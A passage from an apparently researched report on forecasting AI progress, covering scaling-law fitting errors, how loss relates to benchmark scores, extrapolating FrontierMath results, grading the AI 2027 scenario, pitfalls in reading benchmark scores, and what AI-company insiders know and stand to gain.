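DeepMind's formula also contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in DeepMind's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, then refitted the formula. The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, though DeepMind had used 20. Their error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged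 the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35, b = 0.37) imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

Besiroglu and colleagues found this error without training any models. They needed statistical skill, patience and a suspicion that the error margins were implausibly narrow. Porian's corrections, however, drew on the knowledge that a warm-up can be too long for a small model, which is the kind of detail people learn by training models.

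### How far a fit can reach

Fits that make similar predictions within the range of the data can differ much more when extrapolated far beyond it. For Chinchilla itself, the original and corrected constants predict losses of 1.94 and 1.97. For a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data, they predict 1.69 and 1.82, a gap about four times as wide.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the computation of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they implied for a given loss. Some of that spread arose because the usual fitting method failed to find the best constants, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible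 still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the small runs and the large one widens.

The small runs also have to be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A researcher who tried 16 combinations could easily have concluded, as many researchers did, that results from small models don't help predict those of large ones.

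Lourie and colleagues found that extrapolation took judgement even with well-tuned models. They compared two places to put the transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers within a manageable range. When they let each design have its own value of E, the older design (post-norm) seemed likely to do better eventually, at sizes larger than they had tested. When they assumed that both designs had the same E, the newer one (pre-norm) stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every size and did better near the tested sizes, where the fit was most reliable. Labs had already settled on pre-norm after about three years of argument. Experience helps researchers with this kind of forecast because they can better judge which parts of a fitted curve to ignore.

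### From loss to test scores

Most people outside a lab care about what a model will be able to do, not its loss. Recent studies disagree about how well loss predicts capabilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On others it jumped, got worse, or followed no trend. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's, even though both groups had trained on the same text.

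Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results by predicting test scores directly from computation, without predicting the loss first (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). They kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, fitted a simple curve to smaller runs, and predicted the scores of models that had used up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

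*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports good results with loss itself. Models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching the data, all fell on a single curve relating loss to test scores. But in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families and found that loss on ordinary web text barely helped to rank them on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. Measuring how closely each model's predictions followed worked solutions to the test problems raised the correlation to 0.81.

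These results conflict less than they seem to. Loss is a good guide to ability when a lab compares its own models and holds the data fixed, but a poor one across models that learned from different data or were trained differently afterwards. Lourie, Cho and colleagues, who rely on loss in their own method, say that it stops working as a stand-in for ability once the data changes.

A practitioner inside a lab can therefore forecast well how the next model will score if the training recipe stays the same and the run is several times larger. But the recipe changes over two or three years, so a forecast that far ahead requires predicting which new methods will appear and how well they will work. A scaling law fitted to the old recipe doesn't contain that information.

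### Extrapolating a published score

Anyone can extrapolate published scores. Those on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, are a good example because they rose from almost nothing to nearly full marks in less than two years.

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because a straight line eventually passes 100%. Forecasters often convert them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) says his earlier forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated this.

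| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.89 |
| December 2024 | 24% | −1.15 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wants to predict the score for September 2026. Measured from December 2024, the log-odds had risen by 0.78 in twelve months, or 0.065 a month. Nine more months at that rate would bring them to 0.21, a score of 55%. Measured from November 2024 instead, they had risen by 3.52 in thirteen months, or 0.27 a month. Nine more months at that rate would bring them to 2.06, a score of 89%.

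Moving the starting point by one month changes the forecast by 34 percentage points. More than three-quarters of the rise up to the end of 2025 happened in that month, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The first forecast treats o3 as a one-off jump followed by slower progress. The second, which treats such jumps as part of the trend, was much closer but still too low.

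OpenAI ran the December 2024 evaluation, but Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, ran the one that produced the 40.7% score. Epoch's best score for o3 was only 18.7%. Using 18.7% as the December 2024 score raises the first forecast from 55% to 61%, so the change of evaluator explains little of the forecast's error. Todd doesn't say who ran the evaluation that produced the 94% score, or which problems it used. If the set of problems changed, that score may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

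Experience of training models might have helped a forecaster choose the starting point if they were working on reasoning models at the time and could see whether more training was still producing gains. But that is mostly knowledge of recent results, which someone who had spent ten years on image recognition wouldn't have had. A forecaster who thought the two readings of o3 equally likely would have predicted 72%, the average of 55% and 89%. In this simple model, learning which reading was right would have moved the forecast by 17 points, so that is roughly the most that inside knowledge of o3 could have changed it.

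Forecasts made at the time show how hard the choice was. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, some before OpenAI announced o3 and some after. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But Epoch AI's review of the survey shows that this was partly luck, because the early answers were too low and those given after the announcement were slightly too high.

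The reviewer had done worse. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and in hindsight he thinks even 75% wasn't an unreasonable forecast. He now says he read too much into o3's jump. Todd went wrong in the other direction, predicting in August 2025 that the score would be only 32% at the end of 2026. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends.

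### A scenario built on trends

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, based its forecast on the fast trend. It describes AI progress month by month until AI systems take over AI research in 2027, and much of it comes from extending trends in computation, coding ability and revenue. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, not on training models. Lifland had done some research on making models robust but was better known as a successful competitive forecaster. By this report's definitions, both men fall somewhere between practitioners and outsiders.

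In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they predicted, so twelve months of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in October Todd put it at 70% to 90%.

Accuracy varied widely among the predictions behind this total. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. For the length of coding task that AI agents can complete, the grade depends on which prediction one uses, because the published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as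 the underlying model implied.

Because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, their choices about how to combine the results matter. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Either way, the scenario was modestly too fast at a time when, according to Todd, nearly everyone else was too slow. Extending fast trends worked fairly well and didn't require having trained a large model.

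### Predicting when a trend will break

Even if anyone can extend a trend line, experience may help people see when the trend is about to change. In March 2022, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues correctly said that labs should stop making models bigger without adding data. Their evidence came from training hundreds of models to test the question.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an AI conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to take data from. He seems to have been at least partly right about the size of training runs. Labs don't publish the figures, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. But a forecaster who lowered their expectations for AI as a whole because of the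 talk would have done badly, since OpenAI announced o3 a week later and progress continued through other methods. A practitioner can be right that one method is reaching its limits and still tell us little about the overall trend, because someone else may soon make a different method work.

Other predicted limits never appeared. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. In the AI Digest survey, some people gave low forecasts for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, reasoning that language models struggle with images. The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the median forecast was 62%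 and the result was 82%. Epoch AI thinks one reason for the underestimate is that people argued from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

People outside the field make this mistake as well. Neither Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, nor the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is known for training large models. In July 2025 Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

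Trends sometimes slow without warning, as scores on SWE-bench Verified did in 2025. The survey's median forecast for the end of that year was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Some respondents had given a good technical reason for optimism: coding tasks suit reasoning models especially well. Epoch AI's reviewer still finds the shortfall slightly puzzling.

We can't infer from these examples how often practitioners are right about breaks, because that would require checking every such prediction, including the forgotten ones. But Hoffmann and colleagues named the quantity that would change, gave the size of the change, and trained a model to test it, while LeCun argued from what he believed text could contain. When a practitioner says that a trend is about to end, it helps to ask which experiment suggested it and what score they expect instead. If they can't answer, the trend is usually the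 better guide for the next year or so.

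## Reading a benchmark score: what practitioners see and outsiders miss

Extrapolating from benchmark scores makes sense only if the scores mean roughly what they appear to mean. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about a model's ability rather than a direct measurement of it, and that the inference rests on assumptions about what counts as being able to do the task. People who run evaluations learn how fragile this inference is because they see the same model get very different scores on the same test.

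For example, Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. A practitioner would want to know several things about the test and how the model was run before drawing conclusions from that score.

### From the test questions to the headline

A model can score well because the test questions and their solutions were in its training data, a problem called *contamination*. Epoch AI guarded against this by commissioning new problems and publishing only a few samples, which don't count towards the score. That keeps the scored problems off the internet, but a lab that tests its own model still needs a copy of them.

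*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025 by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, drew a comment from someone who had contributed problems to FrontierMath. The commenter thought OpenAI was probably working to raise its score on it, at least indirectly, and mentioned talk of a subset of problems that Epoch kept from the company. A practitioner would ask for the score on that subset, because a model that has memorised answers does worse on problems its makers couldn't see. At the time, nobody seemed to have published that score.

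Answer keys also contain mistakes. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, told Pillay that about 10% of FrontierMath's answers were probably wrong, which he considered normal for machine learning benchmarks. If so, o3 had really solved about 28% of the problems that had a correct answer, slightly above its reported score. The errors matter much more for high scores, since a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 90%. A model scored 94% in September 2026, so either Epoch had corrected many of the mistakes or there were fewer than Besiroglu thought. A practitioner would also check whether the model had ever given one of the key's wrong answers, because a model that works problems out for itself is unlikely to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

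Some tests have a maximum score for other reasons. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for matching human experts, so scores can go above 1. Each task has an estimated limit, from 1.25 to 2.53, and the seven limits average 1.82. Epoch AI found that some people in the AI Digest survey had forecast more than 1.82 for the end of 2025, probably because they hadn't considered the limit. They could have calculated it from figures in the survey. The final score, 1.13, came from a run on five of the seven tasks. Depending on which five, the maximum was between 1.54 and 2.03, so 1.13 isn't strictly comparable with a score on all seven.

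Scores can stall below the maximum that a benchmark's faulty problems allow. When scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped at about 81% in 2025, Epoch's reviewer doubted that faulty problems were the cause. Separate analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and in Epoch's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools and computation to draw out a model's best performance. It can change a score greatly, as it did for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3.

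| Who ran FrontierMath on o3-mini | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One try per problem, with a tool for running Python code | 32% |
| OpenAI | Eight tries per problem | 20% |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's own software for running the model | 11% |

With roughly 300 problems, each score has a standard error of two or three points, so chance can't explain a gap of 21. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and that the model often used the time to catch its own mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that prompts, surrounding software and computation often differ between tests and real use. Hands-on experience is probably more useful for this check than for any of the others. Someone who has built the software around a model has seen how much a better tool or a longer time limit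 can improve results, and can judge whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up.

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. If a problem counts as solved when any of eight tries succeeds, a 20% score could come from a model that solves the same fifth of the problems every time, or from one with only a 2.8% chance of solving any given problem on each try, since 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁸ is about 0.20. Without the single-try score, a reader can't tell a fairly reliable solver from a very unreliable one.

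OpenAI's score for o3 was also higher than Epoch's 18.7%, but both figures could be right. A lab's figure may show what a model can do with a lot of computation, while an independent tester's is usually closer to what a customer would get.

The test may also change, and repairing a broken task can raise scores even when no model has improved. Scores on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. In July of that year, its makers changed most of the task instructions and scoring programs, and on XLANG's *OSWorld* page they asked users to compare their results with the new figures. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark separately and found that the makers had since changed another 10% of the instructions.

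About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the model must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the scoring program looks for particular elements on the page. If TripAdvisor redesigned the page, no model could pass.

One of Epoch's reviewers inspected all 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark whose name suggests a test of clicking through windows and menus. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. The survey respondents who expected trouble with images probably didn't know that nearly half the tasks make so little use of them. An outsider with enough patience could also have found this out by reading the tasks.

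### Taking a high score as ability at the job

Glazer knew FrontierMath as well as anyone, and when he saw that o3 had scored 25% on it, he expected the model to "crush the IMO". The former medallist tested o3-mini, which had scored even higher, at 32%, on problems from a Hungarian school competition. It did somewhat worse than he had in ninth grade, and as far as he knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem.

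He explained that FrontierMath asks for answers a computer can check, such as a number or a matrix, while mathematicians mostly write proofs. He had helped choose problems for competitions that require numerical answers, and found it surprisingly hard to make the problems creative. In his experience, someone who has seen enough of these problems usually spots the main idea at once, and the hard part is calculating correctly.

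Glazer had used the ordinary chat interface, so part of the gap came from elicitation. The gap also closed quickly. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models reached near-parity with the world's top high-school competitors in 2025. Glazer was wrong about the model he used, but a forecaster who had expected strong olympiad results within a year would have done well.

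Headlines can claim much more than this. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* suggested that a top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, might point to the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google's Gemini 3 had just scored 48.4%, and the experts in the article stressed that this score did not mean AGI had arrived.

Comparisons with people can also mislead. A newspaper could have reported at the end of 2025 that AI had matched humans at using computers, because OSWorld's original human testers scored 72%. But those testers were college students, some of whom were probably learning unfamiliar programs, and they worked on an earlier version of the tasks. Most of the tasks take a person only a few minutes, and matching the testers' score doesn't show whether a model could do a day's office work, which also involves choosing what to do.

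### Taking one silly failure as proof of incapacity

Screenshots of chatbots failing at easy questions spread quickly, and people often take them as proof that the models can't really count, see or reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from failures like these. The Google team wrote easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept the questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. The final test has 136 families, each with one such question and three close variants. The team ran 18 models, nearly all newer than those five, six times on every question.

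The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

The drop is less alarming than it looks, because sixteen correct answers in a row is a severe requirement. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right in only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

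Failing one variant of a question proves little about a model's ability. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family of four variants, it usually made errors on only one of them. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A screenshot of a wrong answer to that variant would have persuaded many people that the models lacked an ability they were showing on nearly identical questions.

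An occasional failure still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests, because the team chose questions that models had failed. People working with pen and paper got 91% of the 136 original questions right, less than the best models scored on the full set. The team had already removed every question that more than one of its four human testers got wrong. It didn't ask people to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

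Someone who runs models can often guess which failures will disappear with more computation. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. An experienced evaluator would also ask what counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% if refusals had been marked correct. Kelly and colleagues treated refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. That is reasonable, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model can't count.

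### How long mathematicians expected FrontierMath to last

An expert in a benchmark's subject can judge its questions better than most machine learning researchers can. In late 2024 Epoch asked prominent mathematicians to look at FrontierMath problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, called them "extremely challenging". According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Tao thought there were basically two ways to solve them in the near term, either asking a specialist or having somebody like a graduate student in a related field work with AI and algebra software. AI World reports that he predicted the hardest group would "resist AIs for several years".

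When the benchmark came out, Epoch considered about a quarter of its problems to be at research level. OpenAI's score of 25% a month later didn't refute Tao's prediction, because o3 might have solved only easier problems. The score of 94% in September 2026, less than two years after the prediction, almost certainly refuted it. Assuming the mix of problems was the same, the model must have solved at least 76% of the hardest quarter, even if every problem it missed was in that quarter.

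Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, two other Fields medallists and an olympiad expert about when AI would do mathematical research, a separate question from how long a benchmark would last. Tao pointed out that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers to learn from, and that models were bad at learning from a failed attempt. He thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three or four years. Richard Borcherds guessed it would overtake human researchers in about ten years. Two years later, Kelly and colleagues' list of language models' recent achievements included a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

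Tao's description of the models was fair at the time. But Epoch's interviewers brought up reinforcement learning, which none of the mathematicians had mentioned. In this method, a model practises on problems and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI had already used it to make o1, the predecessor of o3, and it helped models notice and fix their mistakes. People who followed machine learning knew that a method already existed to address the weaknesses the mathematicians had identified.

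Difficulty for people was also a poor guide to difficulty for models. A problem can be hard for a mathematician because few people know the field, or because a solution takes weeks. Naskręcki, who wrote one of the problems in a later, harder set, says in Research in Poland (2025) that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach. He also doubts that anyone could solve all 50 problems. A model trained on papers from every field has less trouble with that breadth than a mathematician, who can't specialise in them all.

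Kelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch on easy questions. Their human testers were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions and most accurate on images, while the models showed the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models (the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64).

Technical people made the same mistake. The Epoch reviewer's forecast was too high partly because about three-quarters of FrontierMath's problems were at graduate level or below. In hindsight he concluded that the levels don't cleanly separate what models can solve from what they can't. OpenAI's own results had contained a sign of this, since o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest group, not much less than its 32% overall.

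### What subject experts see in a correct answer

FrontierMath scores only the final answer. Many answers are numbers with about 30 digits, so a blind guess would almost never succeed. But a solver can sometimes find the right number without being able to prove it. Live Science quotes FrontierMath's creators as saying that a few simple simulations were enough to guess accurately on one problem. They added that such guessing couldn't work on most of the problems because the models' scores were so low, an argument that was much weaker a month later.

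The contributor who commented on the medallist's post said some problems were much easier to guess than others. The contributor had taken care to prevent guessing, but according to the comment, the mathematician Daniel Litt had written that he hadn't fully absorbed that requirement. Telling the guessable problems from the rest takes someone who knows what a proof would need. A practitioner without the mathematics would count correct answers to both kinds equally.

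Experts find such things only if they look closely. The medallist needed five minutes to see that the first of the public sample problems made no sense as written, because a definition was faulty. The samples had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the mistake. The problem's author agreed that the formula was wrong but said models seemed to have inferred its intended meaning.

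A reviewer may also need to know the subject to judge whether a question is fair. One OSWorld task asks the model to align the first text box on a slide to the right. One of Epoch's two reviewers considered this fatally ambiguous because "align" could refer to the box or to the text inside it, while the other thought the intended meaning could reasonably be guessed. In general, the more a reviewer knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less often they found a task's instructions hopelessly unclear.

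Subject knowledge matters even more when a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which introduces a later benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI asks whether the problems that AI had solved so far were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Specialists in the subject can usually answer these questions, unlike most machine learning researchers. In The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro often gave him approaches to open problems that looked promising but failed when he examined them. A reader without his training could easily have mistaken them for progress.

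### Whether practitioners read scores better

No study seems to have compared what practitioners, subject experts and the public conclude from the same benchmark result. The belief that practitioners read scores better therefore rests on cases like those above. These are mixed, since Glazer and Epoch's reviewer both drew wrong conclusions from a test they knew well.

Research on the general public suggests why the two opposite errors are so common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who believes this will expect a model that excels at mathematics to be good at everything, and will take a failure at counting mugs as a sign that it isn't really good at mathematics. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier experiments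 in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another, which they did well for other people but badly for language models.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an AI tool fails at easy tasks. The researchers showed 577 American adults a tool attempting ten diagrams and making one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The researchers were surprised that bids were almost the same whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents).

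People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI were an exception. After seeing five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI every week. This suggests that familiarity with AI makes people less likely to overreact to silly mistakes. But Anthis and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and following AI news is very different from running evaluations.

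The result may also depend on how researchers ask. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that was supposed to spot anyone near a railway track. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing one that a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 points more than that. Ratings cost nothing to give, whereas Anthis's participants were bidding for a chance to earn money, so they had a reason to count the errors and ignore how foolish each one looked.

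Technical education alone may not help much. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to work out which steps in a model's written reasoning had caused later ones. They averaged 29% correct, against 25% for guessing, and neither a scientific or technical background nor frequent use of AI made any difference. People who evaluate models for a living might have done better, but the study did not single them out and nobody else has tested them. The task also did not involve benchmark scores.

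## What people inside AI companies know, and what they stand to gain

Employees of AI companies see unpublished results, which can improve their forecasts even if they are no more skilled at forecasting. A researcher who has already used next spring's model will predict next spring's scores well, but so would an office manager who had seen the same results. When people leave the company, they keep their skill but lose this access, and what they remember goes out of date as the company trains new models.

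### What employees can see

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart showing how the pretraining loss of the company's models had fallen since GPT-3.5. He proposed that labs use loss to help set limits on how fast they advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own curve and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

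Anthropic's new charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. An Anthropic employee forecasting the best public model of spring 2027 could therefore rely partly on the scores of models that already existed.

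Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. (Training DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 1/170 of 10²⁶ operations.) Outsiders usually have to guess such figures. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading models.

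Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and chip supplies, had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations on about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he lowered the number of chips to about 25,000 and assumed a number format that allows half as many operations per second, which together cut his estimate to a quarter. He also cut his forecast for a leading model of 2027 from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷. He pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

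An error like this can badly distort a forecast. Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would have taken 40 times its predecessor's computation. An outsider thinks the company used ten times as much computation as before, so credits better methods with the remaining factor of 4. In fact the company used only 2.5 times as much, so better methods contributed a factor of 16. Chips are now scarce, so the next model can use only twice as much computation as this one.

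| | Outsider's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in computation | 10× | 2.5× |
| Gain from better methods | 4× | 16× |
| Total gain | 40× | 40× |
| Next model, with twice the computation and the same gain from methods | 8× | 32× |

The outsider expects far too sharp a slowdown and would also overestimate how much a legal limit on computation would hold AI back.

If the outsider had overestimated both models fourfold, their estimate of the growth rate would be right, and so would their forecast for that company. But they would be wrong about its competitors, because they would think a rival needed four times as much computation as it does to build an equal model. The computation used to build notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. A rival growing at that rate would catch up almost a year sooner than the outsider expected.

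An outsider who knows a company's total spending on computing, but not how it is divided, can easily guess too high for the final training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to experiments, other training runs and serving customers. An accountant who knew nothing about training but had seen the bill for each run would have known better than Nesov.

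Interpreting private results takes skill. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. These differences came from reinforcement learning, so an employee who tracked only the loss would have missed the progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities haven't sped up as much, and researchers disagree about what this means.

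Outsiders can help interpret the figures once they have them. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share was under half. Tadepalli attributes part of the acceleration to extra computing for experiments, which the company has a strong reason to buy if AI lets researchers test more ideas.

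### Reasons to distrust insiders, and their reply

Many people at AI companies own shares that are worth more when investors expect fast progress. This gives them a reason to exaggerate in public. It may also affect what they sincerely believe, because people are slow to accept evidence that would make them poorer.

Employees of an AI company may agree about AI progress because of who joins, rather than what they learn there. Suppose one engineer in five expects AI to transform the economy within a few years, and these engineers are five times as likely as the others to join an AI company. Then 56% of the company's recruits will hold that view on their first day, so their agreement doesn't amount to hundreds of separate confirmations. Differences that surveys find between industry and academic researchers may also reflect who joins each group.

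Practitioners who have left the big labs don't always share the labs' optimism. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence felt about a decade away. The same year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI would quite likely be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two or three years. Both men know how to train large models, so lack of hands-on experience can't explain the difference. Amodei's access to information inside Anthropic might explain it, but so might what he stands to gain as its chief executive.

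Employees may keep quiet to avoid embarrassing their colleagues, and those who have promised confidentiality can't describe a failed training run. The company announces its successes, so outsiders get a biased sample even if every statement is true. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Gary Marcus similarly objected, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), that the company hadn't explained its procedure or said how often it failed. He thought the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever method for subjects where a computer can check the answer. These omissions are a good reason to be careful about forecasting from the results to other kinds of work, though not to doubt the proofs, which anyone with the training can check.

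Warnings can also be good for business, since a company that says AI may soon be dangerous implies that its own product is powerful. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win corporate customers. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said of AI leaders' frightening predictions that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Fortune. Huang also has an interest, because a slowdown in AI would hurt sales of Nvidia's chips.

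Insiders reply that they have mostly been right. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take "a year or two". He added that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would get. A year or two is a wide margin for someone who sometimes makes predictions in months, and people tend to remember their past expectations as more accurate than they were.

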